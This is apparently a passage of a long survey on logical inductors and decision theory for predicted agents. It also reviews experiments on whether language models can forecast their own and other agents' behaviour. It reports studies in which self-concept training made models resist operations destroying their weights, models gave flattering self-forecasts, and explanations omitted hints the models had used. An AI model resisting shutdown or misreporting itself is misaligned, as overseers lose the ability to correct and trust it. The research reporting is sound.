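The price ends up so close to 0.8 that no fast trader can work out whether it is below 0.8. X is true on the days when the price is slightly below 0.8 and false on the others. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the proportion of true versions keeps coming back arbitrarily close to 80%. A reflective oracle answers such cases at random, whereas a logical inductor is deterministic and only looks random to programs with less computing time. A program with enough time to calculate the day's exact price can determine whether X is true.

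### What an inductor knows about itself

A logical inductor also learns what its own prices are. Suppose a fast program can write out a series of sentences. If the inductor's price for the nth sentence on day n is clearly between 0.6 and 0.7, then its price that day for "that price is between 0.6 and 0.7" is close to 1. If the first price is clearly outside that range, the second is close to 0. The margin that counts as "clearly" shrinks over time. The guarantee doesn't cover prices at the boundary, which is where X causes trouble.

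An inductor also has sensible beliefs about its future prices. Today's price for a sentence approaches the price it expects to set later, so it never expects to become more confident on average. If it supposes that its future price for a sentence will be above 0.95, its current price for that sentence under that supposition is at least about 0.95. The exact theorem uses a blurred threshold, because sharp thresholds bring back the paradox. Suppose a sentence states that its own price next year will be below 0.5. If that price is 0.5 or more, the sentence is false, and the inductor is right not to trust its future price.

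An inductor also becomes confident that its own axioms don't lead to a contradiction in proofs of bounded length. For any computable function f, the price on day n of "Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols" approaches 1 as n grows. A PrudentBot with limited searches may need short proofs of such statements, but an inductor can become confident in them even if no short proofs exist. It never becomes certain that arithmetic is consistent in general, because arithmetic can't prove that.

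### Running time

The algorithm is computable but too slow to be practical, because it searches through lists of prices for a growing collection of sentences. Its exact running time depends on the order in which it lists traders and prices.

Even with a faster search, a user wouldn't know how long to wait. Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence and any ε, a day after which the sentence's price must be above 1 − ε if it is a theorem. We could then decide whether any sentence is a theorem by running two searches at once, one for a proof and one for an ε where the price is still at or below 1 − ε after the deadline. Every theorem has a proof, and the price of a non-theorem settles below 1, so one search would always succeed. But no program can decide which sentences are theorems of arithmetic, so no program can calculate these deadlines.

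The theory of logical induction gives no guarantee to an agent with one opponent and ten minutes to choose. The agent also can't make the inductor concentrate on that opponent. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as impractical and compare it to Solomonoff induction, which is uncomputable but has influenced practical methods of combining forecasts. They suggest trying a limited set of very fast traders and finding prices by gradient descent.

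### Actions the agent never tries

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) reports that the obvious way to choose with a logical inductor fails, for a reason that Garrabrant identified in 2017. That method is to calculate the expected payoff given each action and take the action with the highest.

Consider again the agent that chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. Suppose the market gives these probabilities:

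| Sentence | Price |
| --- | --- |
| The agent takes the five and gets $5 | 0.999 |
| The agent takes the ten and gets $10 | 0.0002 |
| The agent takes the ten and gets nothing | 0.0008 |

The expected payoff given the ten is 0.0002 × 10 / 0.001 = $2, so the agent takes the five. Every price is then within 0.001 of the truth, but the forecast for the ten is wrong by $8. As the agent becomes more certain that it will take the five, the prices in the last two rows can both shrink towards 0 while their ratio stays the same. Even a proof that the ten pays $10 doesn't help, because the proof only forces the last price towards 0, and that price is already shrinking towards 0.

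A trader who notices the mistake can bet on the payoff given that the agent takes the ten. But that bet is void whenever the agent takes the five, so the trader never earns anything by correcting the price.

Forced exploration solves this by making the agent take each action occasionally, whatever it expects. The agent can do this without an outside source of randomness by exploring whenever the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 0.01" is true. That happens on about 1% of days, and fast traders can't predict which ones.

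If one action loses $1,000, exploring it in 1% of rounds costs $10 per round on average. An agent can reduce this cost by exploring less over time. If it explores with probability 1/n in round n, it makes about 14 experiments on average in the first million rounds and never stops exploring completely. However, exploring less often doesn't protect the agent from an action that would destroy it the first time it tried it.

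An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from exploration if someone is predicting it. In one version of Troll Bridge, the troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses as an experiment. Crossing deliberately is safe, but an agent that starts out expecting an explosion crosses only as an experiment, so the bridge blows up each time and reinforces that expectation.

### Choosing a policy with an early market

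Policy selection, the two-stage method that avoids working out a predictor's forecast too soon, was designed for logical inductors. To act on day n, the agent uses the prices from a much earlier day f(n) to pick the policy with the highest expected payoff. The policy is a program that reads the day-n prices and outputs an action.

The agent considers a list of policies that grows over time so that it eventually includes the best one. If the list grows too fast, the policy with the highest estimate will often be one that the early market has overrated. abramdemski argues that slow growth prevents this, because traders then have time to identify the top-rated policies and bet against them. The agent also explores, so it ends up taking the ten-dollar bill.

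The early market is most useful when an agent would choose a better policy without knowing some fact. Suppose a predictor computes a distant digit of π. If the digit is odd, it asks the agent for $100. If the digit is even, it gives $10,000 to an agent that would have paid. An agent that already knows the digit is odd can only lose by paying. But if the early market assigns each case a probability of 0.5, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950. An agent that relies on this market therefore pays, provided the digit is too hard to compute by day f(n). For the agent to pay when the digit is easier to compute, f must grow more slowly, which makes the agent rely on cruder beliefs for longer.

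It is less clear what happens when two such agents meet. abramdemski suggests that each might cooperate with a probability slightly higher than the probability it assigns to the other cooperating. Two agents that do this push each other towards full cooperation. But this isn't an equilibrium, since either could gain by cooperating slightly less often.

Policy selection still fails against the troll that punishes experiments, even if the agent starts out believing that crossing is safe:

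1. Suppose there is a proof that crossing leads to an explosion, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. By a late enough day, the market's prices reflect the proof, so the agent wouldn't have chosen to cross. It must be exploring.
3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge.
4. So if there is a proof that crossing leads to an explosion, it does. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof.

From then on, the agent crosses only as an experiment.

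A commenter proposed using an even earlier market to decide how to use the early one. The timing problem then applies to the earlier market, which someone still has to choose. A policy is also fixed once chosen, so the agent benefits from later thinking only in ways the policy allows.

### Testing hypotheses by their promises

Oesterheld and colleagues avoid conditional forecasts. Their agent faces a series of decisions, and in each round it picks an option, estimates its reward, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory does not define a reward for the options the agent didn't take.

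The agent learns from a collection of hypotheses, which might be all programs that run within some time limit. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. A *boundedly rational inductive agent* meets two conditions:

- **No overestimation.** In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it gets.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent must have evidence against it. It tests the hypothesis by following its recommendation, and records the reward minus the promise. In the rounds where the agent rejects the hypothesis, the total of this record must fall without limit.

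In the problem with the two bills, with rewards scaled so that $10 is 1, one hypothesis recommends taking the ten and predicts a reward of 1. This prediction is correct in every test, so the hypothesis's record never falls, and the agent can reject it only finitely many times. From some round on, the agent's estimate must be 1. The agent's average reward must then also approach 1, so it takes the ten nearly every time.

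The theory also handles a contrarian environment, where option A always pays 0.5 and option B pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A and 0 if it chooses B. An agent that knew all logical facts would be stuck, because knowing that it will choose A makes B look better. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns from the rewards it receives. The prediction that taking A will pay 0.5 is always correct, while the prediction that taking B will pay 1 is too high by 1 in every test, so the agent settles on A.

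Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the wealth it has. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and receives the reward. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance, for example 1/(n × i²) in round n for hypothesis i. Every hypothesis receives an unlimited amount over time, so it can always afford another test eventually, but the total paid out per round shrinks towards zero. If "take B, and get 1" is first on the list, it receives about 14.4 in the first million rounds. Once it has to bid at least 0.5 to beat its rival, it loses at least 0.5 each time it wins the auction, so it wastes fewer than 30 of those rounds.

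This agent needs much less computing time than a logical inductor. If every hypothesis runs in time proportional to g(t), the agent runs in time g(t) multiplied by a factor that can grow as slowly as the builder likes. Under mild conditions, no agent can achieve the same guarantees in time proportional to g(t). However, the guarantees again hold only in the long run. Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory could specify how an agent should best use, for example, ten hours of computing on any given problem.

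### What these agents choose

The main guarantee is that if a fast program can identify an option that gives a reward of at least L whenever the agent takes it, the agent's average reward will be at least L in the long run. A similar guarantee, based on average reward, covers options whose rewards are random or merely look random, such as a bet on a distant digit of π.

The agent therefore learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem, because that earns the million. Methods that minimize regret, the shortfall from the best option in hindsight, lead an agent to take both boxes, because in hindsight taking both always looks $1,000 better. That agent usually finds the opaque box empty, which is a good reason not to treat low regret as the test of a rational agent when something predicts the agent.

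The agent judges each decision only by the reward that follows, so it does worse than policy selection in some cases. When the XOR blackmailer's letter arrives, agents that pay find that no disaster has happened. The prediction that paying will be followed by good news therefore comes true, and the agent learns to pay. When a predictor asks for $100 because a digit was odd, the agent refuses because refusing always leaves it with more money.

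When two of these agents play each other, each gets at least its maximin payoff in the long run, which is the most it can guarantee with a single fixed move. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this is the 1 from mutual defection. Oesterheld and colleagues also proved that almost any pattern of play that gives both players more than their maximin payoffs can occur, including steady cooperation in this Prisoner's Dilemma. The agents care only about the current round, so they don't cooperate out of fear of later punishment.

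Cooperation can last if the two agents test defection in the same rounds, because the hypothesis "defect, and get 5" then earns 1 in every test and loses credibility. If they test it in different rounds, each test earns 5 against a cooperating partner, as the hypothesis predicted, and cooperation breaks down. Two exact copies with the same history always make the same move, so both get 3 whenever they cooperate, and they learn to cooperate. For agents from different builders, the theorem shows only that cooperation is possible, and the outcome depends on which of their tests happen to fall in the same rounds.

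## Testing whether language models can predict themselves and other agents

Developers train a language model to predict text and then use it as an agent, for example to write programs or negotiate. The same network is therefore both a predictor and a decision-maker, and researchers can easily test how well it predicts its own decisions. They can ask one copy what it would do in some situation, then put a hundred other copies in that situation with no memory of the question.

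A sound test compares a model's forecast of its own behavior with its measured behavior, because a fluent self-description may be wrong. The model must make the forecast before seeing what it did. A model that forecasts it will rarely lie may be right only because most AI models rarely lie, so researchers should also ask it, as a control, how often AI agents in general lie. If they train a model to forecast itself, they need to measure its behavior again afterwards, since the training may have changed that behavior.

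### Predicting a single answer

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model knows things about itself that others can't learn from examples of its behavior. They trained each model on 30,000 questions about its own answers, such as whether its reply to a given prompt would be an even number, or what the reply's second letter would be. They then trained a different model on the same facts about the first one. Neither model could write out its reasoning before making a prediction.

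On new tasks, Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted it correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted it correctly 36.6% of the time. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama leveled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples, so more data didn't close the gap.

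In a second experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it on 1,000 answers from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it new examples of self-prediction. Where its answers had changed, its forecasts matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7% of the time. They suggest that the model works out its answer internally and then identifies the property it was asked to predict, so its forecasts would change along with its behavior.

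This explanation also fits the failures. The models couldn't forecast properties of long outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. They also had no advantage over other models in predicting whether they would abandon an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%. An operator would want to know about this kind of behavior, but can find the second letter of an answer by running the model.

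Some of a model's apparent self-knowledge is no more accurate than another model's guesses. Researchers had found that a model could report its own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) compared these reports with guesses by other models that saw only the prompt and the generated sentence. The other models did just as well, according to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026).

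Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found that models without special training generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them across four tasks (p = 0.021). In one task, the model first works through an ethical dilemma in ten separate runs, which show how often it chooses each option. It then has to forecast that choice without writing out its reasoning. GPT 5.2's forecasts were much closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate answers to the same dilemmas were.

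The result for GPT 5.2 may not require self-knowledge. Naphade and colleagues examined a smaller model and found that asking for a forecast spread its attention over more of the text. They conjecture that this leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma. If so, asking "what will you eventually choose?" may just prompt a more careful answer. Asking what a careful AI agent would choose would be a useful control. According to the overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the evidence that models have privileged access to their own states is mixed.

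### Predicting a pattern of behavior

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked about rates of behavior instead of single answers, and included the control. Their nine evaluations covered behaviors such as giving in to pushback, demographic bias, lying under pressure and breaking a policy. They tested six small and medium-sized models once each and three leading models both with and without reasoning, which made twelve entries.

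Each evaluation has many conditions. In the test of pushback, each condition is a school or university subject, and the measured rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer in that subject. The model forecasts its rate for every condition, and the score is the correlation between the forecasts and the measured rates. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means the forecasts don't help identify which conditions have higher rates.

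| What the forecaster saw | Model forecasting itself | Control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 for the same question about AI agents in general |
| The model's record in other conditions | 0.19 | 0.28 for a different model reading the same record |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 for the same question about AI agents in general |

The self-forecasts were almost useless when models had only a description. Giving them the exact questions helped, but it helped just as much when they were forecasting the behavior of AI agents in general. The difference of 0.04 in the last row is too small to show that the general question is better. The average of other models' self-forecasts had a correlation of 0.35 with the target model's behavior, compared with 0.24 for the target's own self-forecasts. The average of other models' measured behavior was the best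 predictor, with a correlation of 0.53.

These results would mean little if all models behaved alike, because there would be nothing specific to each model to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimated that about 4% of the measurable variation was specific to each model in a test of general knowledge, compared with about 97% in tests of whether an agent follows a policy. In the two policy tests, models' forecasts of their own behavior had correlations of 0.11 and 0.22 with what they did, while the general question had correlations of −0.09 and 0.02. This difference doesn't demonstrate self-knowledge, because a model's behavior also correlated with other models' forecasts of themselves, at 0.24 and 0.21.

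A model's forecasts of its own behavior may contain a little information specific to that model. After controlling for how other models behave, a model's forecast from the exact questions still had a correlation of 0.12 with its own behavior. But this correlation could come from reading the questions well, without any self-knowledge. The leading models were no better at forecasting themselves than the smaller ones, although the results are too uncertain to rule out a modest advantage.

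The one clear effect of asking a model about itself was a more flattering forecast. For harmful behaviors, models that saw only a description forecast rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Llama 3.3 70B forecast that it would never give in to pushback on any subject. An operator who can't measure a model's behavior directly should therefore ask what a capable AI agent would do, or measure a similar model.

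The two sets of results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Binder and colleagues found an advantage for short answers, which a model may be able to compute internally before predicting them. No single computation contains a rate over hundreds of conversations, so to predict one the model would need some record of its own habits. When Binder and colleagues tested a habit, giving in when asked "Are you sure?", they found no advantage either.

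### Training changes the answer

One way to improve a model's predictions of itself is to train it on measurements of its own behavior. Blandfort and Pawar did this with four models, which learned to forecast the behaviors they had been trained on. But the training also changed those behaviors, so a forecast could be accurate for the model as it was before training and wrong for the trained model that made it. The improvement also didn't carry over to other evaluations, or from predicting how often a model behaves a certain way to predicting its individual answers.

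Training a model to predict its own behavior can change that behavior. This creates a fixed-point problem, like a public forecast that changes the event it predicts. Suppose a model gives in to pushback 40% of the time, and training it to report a rate r changes its actual rate to 0.2 + 0.25r. After it is trained to report 40%, it gives in 30% of the time. If the developers then train it to report 30%, the actual rate becomes 27.5%. Further rounds approach 26.7%, where the report matches the behavior. A model that reacted more strongly to training might never settle, and each round requires a full new set of measurements.

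Training a language model on descriptions of itself can change its behavior considerably. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes models that were each trained to identify with their weights, the running instance, their model family, a goal or their preferences. Although the training texts contained no preferences, intentions or actions, models that learned "I am my parameters" were 45 percentage points more likely than the original models to reject an operation that would destroy those parameters. Across five models, five self-descriptions and three tests, behavior changed in the predicted direction in 72 of 75 comparisons.

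Most of these models became more willing to accept changes to things they didn't identify with, so the training hadn't just made them resist all changes. A developer can therefore partly make a self-description true by training a model on it. If the model then predicts its own behavior accurately, the reason may be that it adopted the description during training, rather than any self-knowledge it already had.

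### Predicting a program from its code

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models can predict other programs. They showed models the source code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, taken from a public library, and asked whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They ran the strategies to get the correct answers.

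The strategies often have revealing names, so two harder versions of the test replaced the class names or scrambled every name in the code.

| Model | Original names | No class names | All names scrambled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |

All four models reasoned before answering. Without reasoning, Mistral Small scored only 40.2% on the original code. Scores dropped only slightly when names were scrambled, which is good evidence that the models followed the logic of the programs and didn't just recognize famous strategies. They made more mistakes on strategies that use random numbers.

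Guessing yes or no at random would get 50%. The task also leaves out the hardest part of mutual prediction, because none of the strategies reads the predictor's code or tries to prove it wrong. They respond only to the moves of their opponent, a fixed program that always cooperates. Running a strategy for ten rounds would have been quicker and more reliable than asking a language model, but two programs that predict each other can't always run each other.

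A second experiment had ten stages. In each stage, two copies of a model called Kimi-K2 each wrote a Python program that could read its opponent's code, and the two programs played ten rounds. Before the next stage, each copy saw the other's last program and the results. Some copies were told to maximize their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped.

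The programs mostly didn't use program equilibria, although they could have. They analyzed their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler and settled on variants of tit for tat, which doesn't need the opponent's code. The copies still reacted to each other's programs between stages, and a judging model classed only 9.9% of later programs as independent of the opponent's previous one. So the models did most of the prediction while writing code, rather than leaving it to the programs as they ran.

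In the other game, players collected colored coins on a grid, and the programs grew more complicated. One deceptive agent wrote a program that simulated its opponent's reply to each possible move. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to model a changing population. The pure score-maximizers took over in the coin game, while either the honest or the deceptive type could take over in the Prisoner's Dilemma, depending on the starting mix.

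These models are now old, and current ones would probably score higher on the code test. Some indirect evidence is that AI agents using Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable models wrote most of the computer-checked proofs for Duclaux and colleagues. The agents proved how programs that search for proofs about each other will behave, which is much harder than following a strategy for ten rounds, though people designed the definitions and the statements to be proved.

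In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), players write their strategies in ordinary prose instead of code, and a language model interprets them. This avoids a problem in a 2013 open-source tournament, where analyzing code was so unreliable that the top programs ignored their opponents' code. But it also means that what each strategy does depends on how the model interprets it.

### Working out who the other player is

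An agent that can't see its opponent's code has to predict the opponent's decisions from its past choices. *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* (2026) tested this with 65 bargaining agents and 33 negotiating agents from a hackathon. With 16 past decisions to learn from, a specialized prediction model beat a language model that forecast the next decision directly. Longer reasoning by the language model had mixed results in a small trial. Stronger models may be easier for an outside observer to predict. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that their choices are more consistent across settings, so an observer needs less data from each setting.

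*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that learn to identify their opponents during play. The agents were small recurrent networks, not language models. They played 100-round Prisoner's Dilemmas, scoring 1 per round for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 2 for defecting alone and −1 for cooperating alone. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a simple random strategy that depended only on the previous round. It was not told which kind of opponent it had.

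Agents trained this way learned to cooperate with each other. They ended up defecting if the researchers told them who their opponent was, or if they had trained only against other learners. So cooperation depended both on training against varied opponents and on having to identify them.

Weis and colleagues traced the cooperation to a surprising cause:

1. An agent that faces many different opponents learns to work out which one it has and adapt to it within a game.
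2. This makes it exploitable. A new agent trained against a frozen copy learned to push it into cooperating while defecting part of the time itself. With one training method, the exploiter earned about 1.25 per round, more than mutual cooperation pays.
3. When two exploiters meet, each pushes the other towards cooperation, and further training reinforces this.

The third step was less reliable with the standard learning method, and some pairs later went back to defecting. The main experiment combined all three steps and ended in cooperation under both methods.

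The other method uses a predictor directly as an agent. One network forecasts the whole game, including the agent's own next move. The agent simulates 15 rounds ahead for each possible move, then chooses moves with higher simulated payoffs with greater probability than the network forecast. The researchers then retrain the network on the new games and all earlier ones, which helps keep its forecasts stable as the agents change. These experiments show that this design can learn to cooperate, but only in a two-move game and with a network far smaller than a language model.

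### Cooperating with a similar model

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that recent language models consistently defect when they play a Prisoner's Dilemma once. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested whether this changes when a model is told that the other player's decision-making is, for example, 70% similar to its own. They asked each of nine models ten times at every level of similarity. Each player got 2 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 3 and the cooperator got 0.

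Six of the nine models went from always defecting at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every similarity level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but never at 100%. The oldest model, GPT-4o, chose more or less at random throughout.

The similarity above which cooperating is better depends on what "70% similar" means. Many models took it as the chance that the other player would match their choice, and assumed that the other player would otherwise defect. At similarity s, cooperating is then worth 2s and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better above 50%. A few models assumed that the other player would otherwise make the opposite choice. Defecting is then worth s + 3(1 − s), so cooperating is better only above 75%.

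This is evidential reasoning, and the models' written explanations support that interpretation. Nearly all the explanations cited the model's own payoff, few mentioned the common good, and at high similarity up to 96% included the argument that similar players would choose alike. These explanations are imperfect evidence because models often leave out what influenced them. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that when researchers planted hints in questions, models used the hints but mentioned them in only a minority of their explanations.

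The models were much worse at judging whether a similarity score was a reason to cooperate. Kundu and colleagues told them that the score came from one of ten tests, including moral dilemmas, personality questions and random coin tosses. The type of test made little difference to the models' choices. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B treated similar coin tosses as no reason to cooperate, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%.

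The researchers then used two methods to calculate real similarity scores for pairs drawn from five models, and let the models play. The first method measured how often two models gave the same answers. The second asked each model to judge the similarity after reading the other model's answers and explanations.

| Basis for the score | Average payoff, measured agreement | Average payoff, models' own judgment |
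| --- | --- | --- |
| Moral dilemmas | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Personality questions | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Newcomb-like problems | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Very hard exam questions | 1.02 | 1.62 |

An average of 1.73 is 73% of the way from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. In the last row, the models answered the exam questions quite differently, yet they judged themselves similar and cooperated after reading each other's explanations. One of the five models, GPT 5.4 mini, had defected at every similarity level. Models that score high by cooperating this readily are easier for such a player to exploit.

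Similarity also seems to matter when models aren't told how similar they are. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* covers 276 pairs of models in eight games. Pairs that represented information in more similar ways cooperated more, but produced less novel work. This correlation doesn't establish that similarity causes cooperation, though the experiments with announced scores show that believing in similarity can cause it. Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, report that models that plan ahead settle consistently into cooperation in simple social dilemmas. They use the idea of an embedded equilibrium to explain this as a result of similarity that the models infer for themselves.

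### Forecasts that the agent reads before acting

These tests measure whether a forecast is right when the agent being predicted never sees it. None of them covers the harder case, in which a language model sees a forecast of its own choice before choosing. A model could pass all of them and still have no correct forecast to announce to an agent that reacts to the forecast.

The closest evidence comes from people. In one experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 participants faced a version of Newcomb's problem five times. After each choice, they saw what an AI had predicted. The AI's method never changed, but its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because the participants' choices moved towards its predictions. Their belief in its accuracy stayed at about 58%. This suggests that forecasts can become self-fulfilling even when they are little better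 than chance. But the participants could react to each forecast only in later rounds.

The similarity experiments suggest that language models would also react to predictions of their own behavior, since a meaningless number in the prompt often changed their choice. The missing test would take only 1,100 runs. A researcher could tell a model that it will cooperate with probability 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and run it 100 times at each level. This would measure how the model's cooperation rate depends on the announced probability (its reaction function), with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points at each level. If the measured rate matches the announced one at any level, the researcher could announce that number to fresh copies and check whether they cooperate at that rate too.
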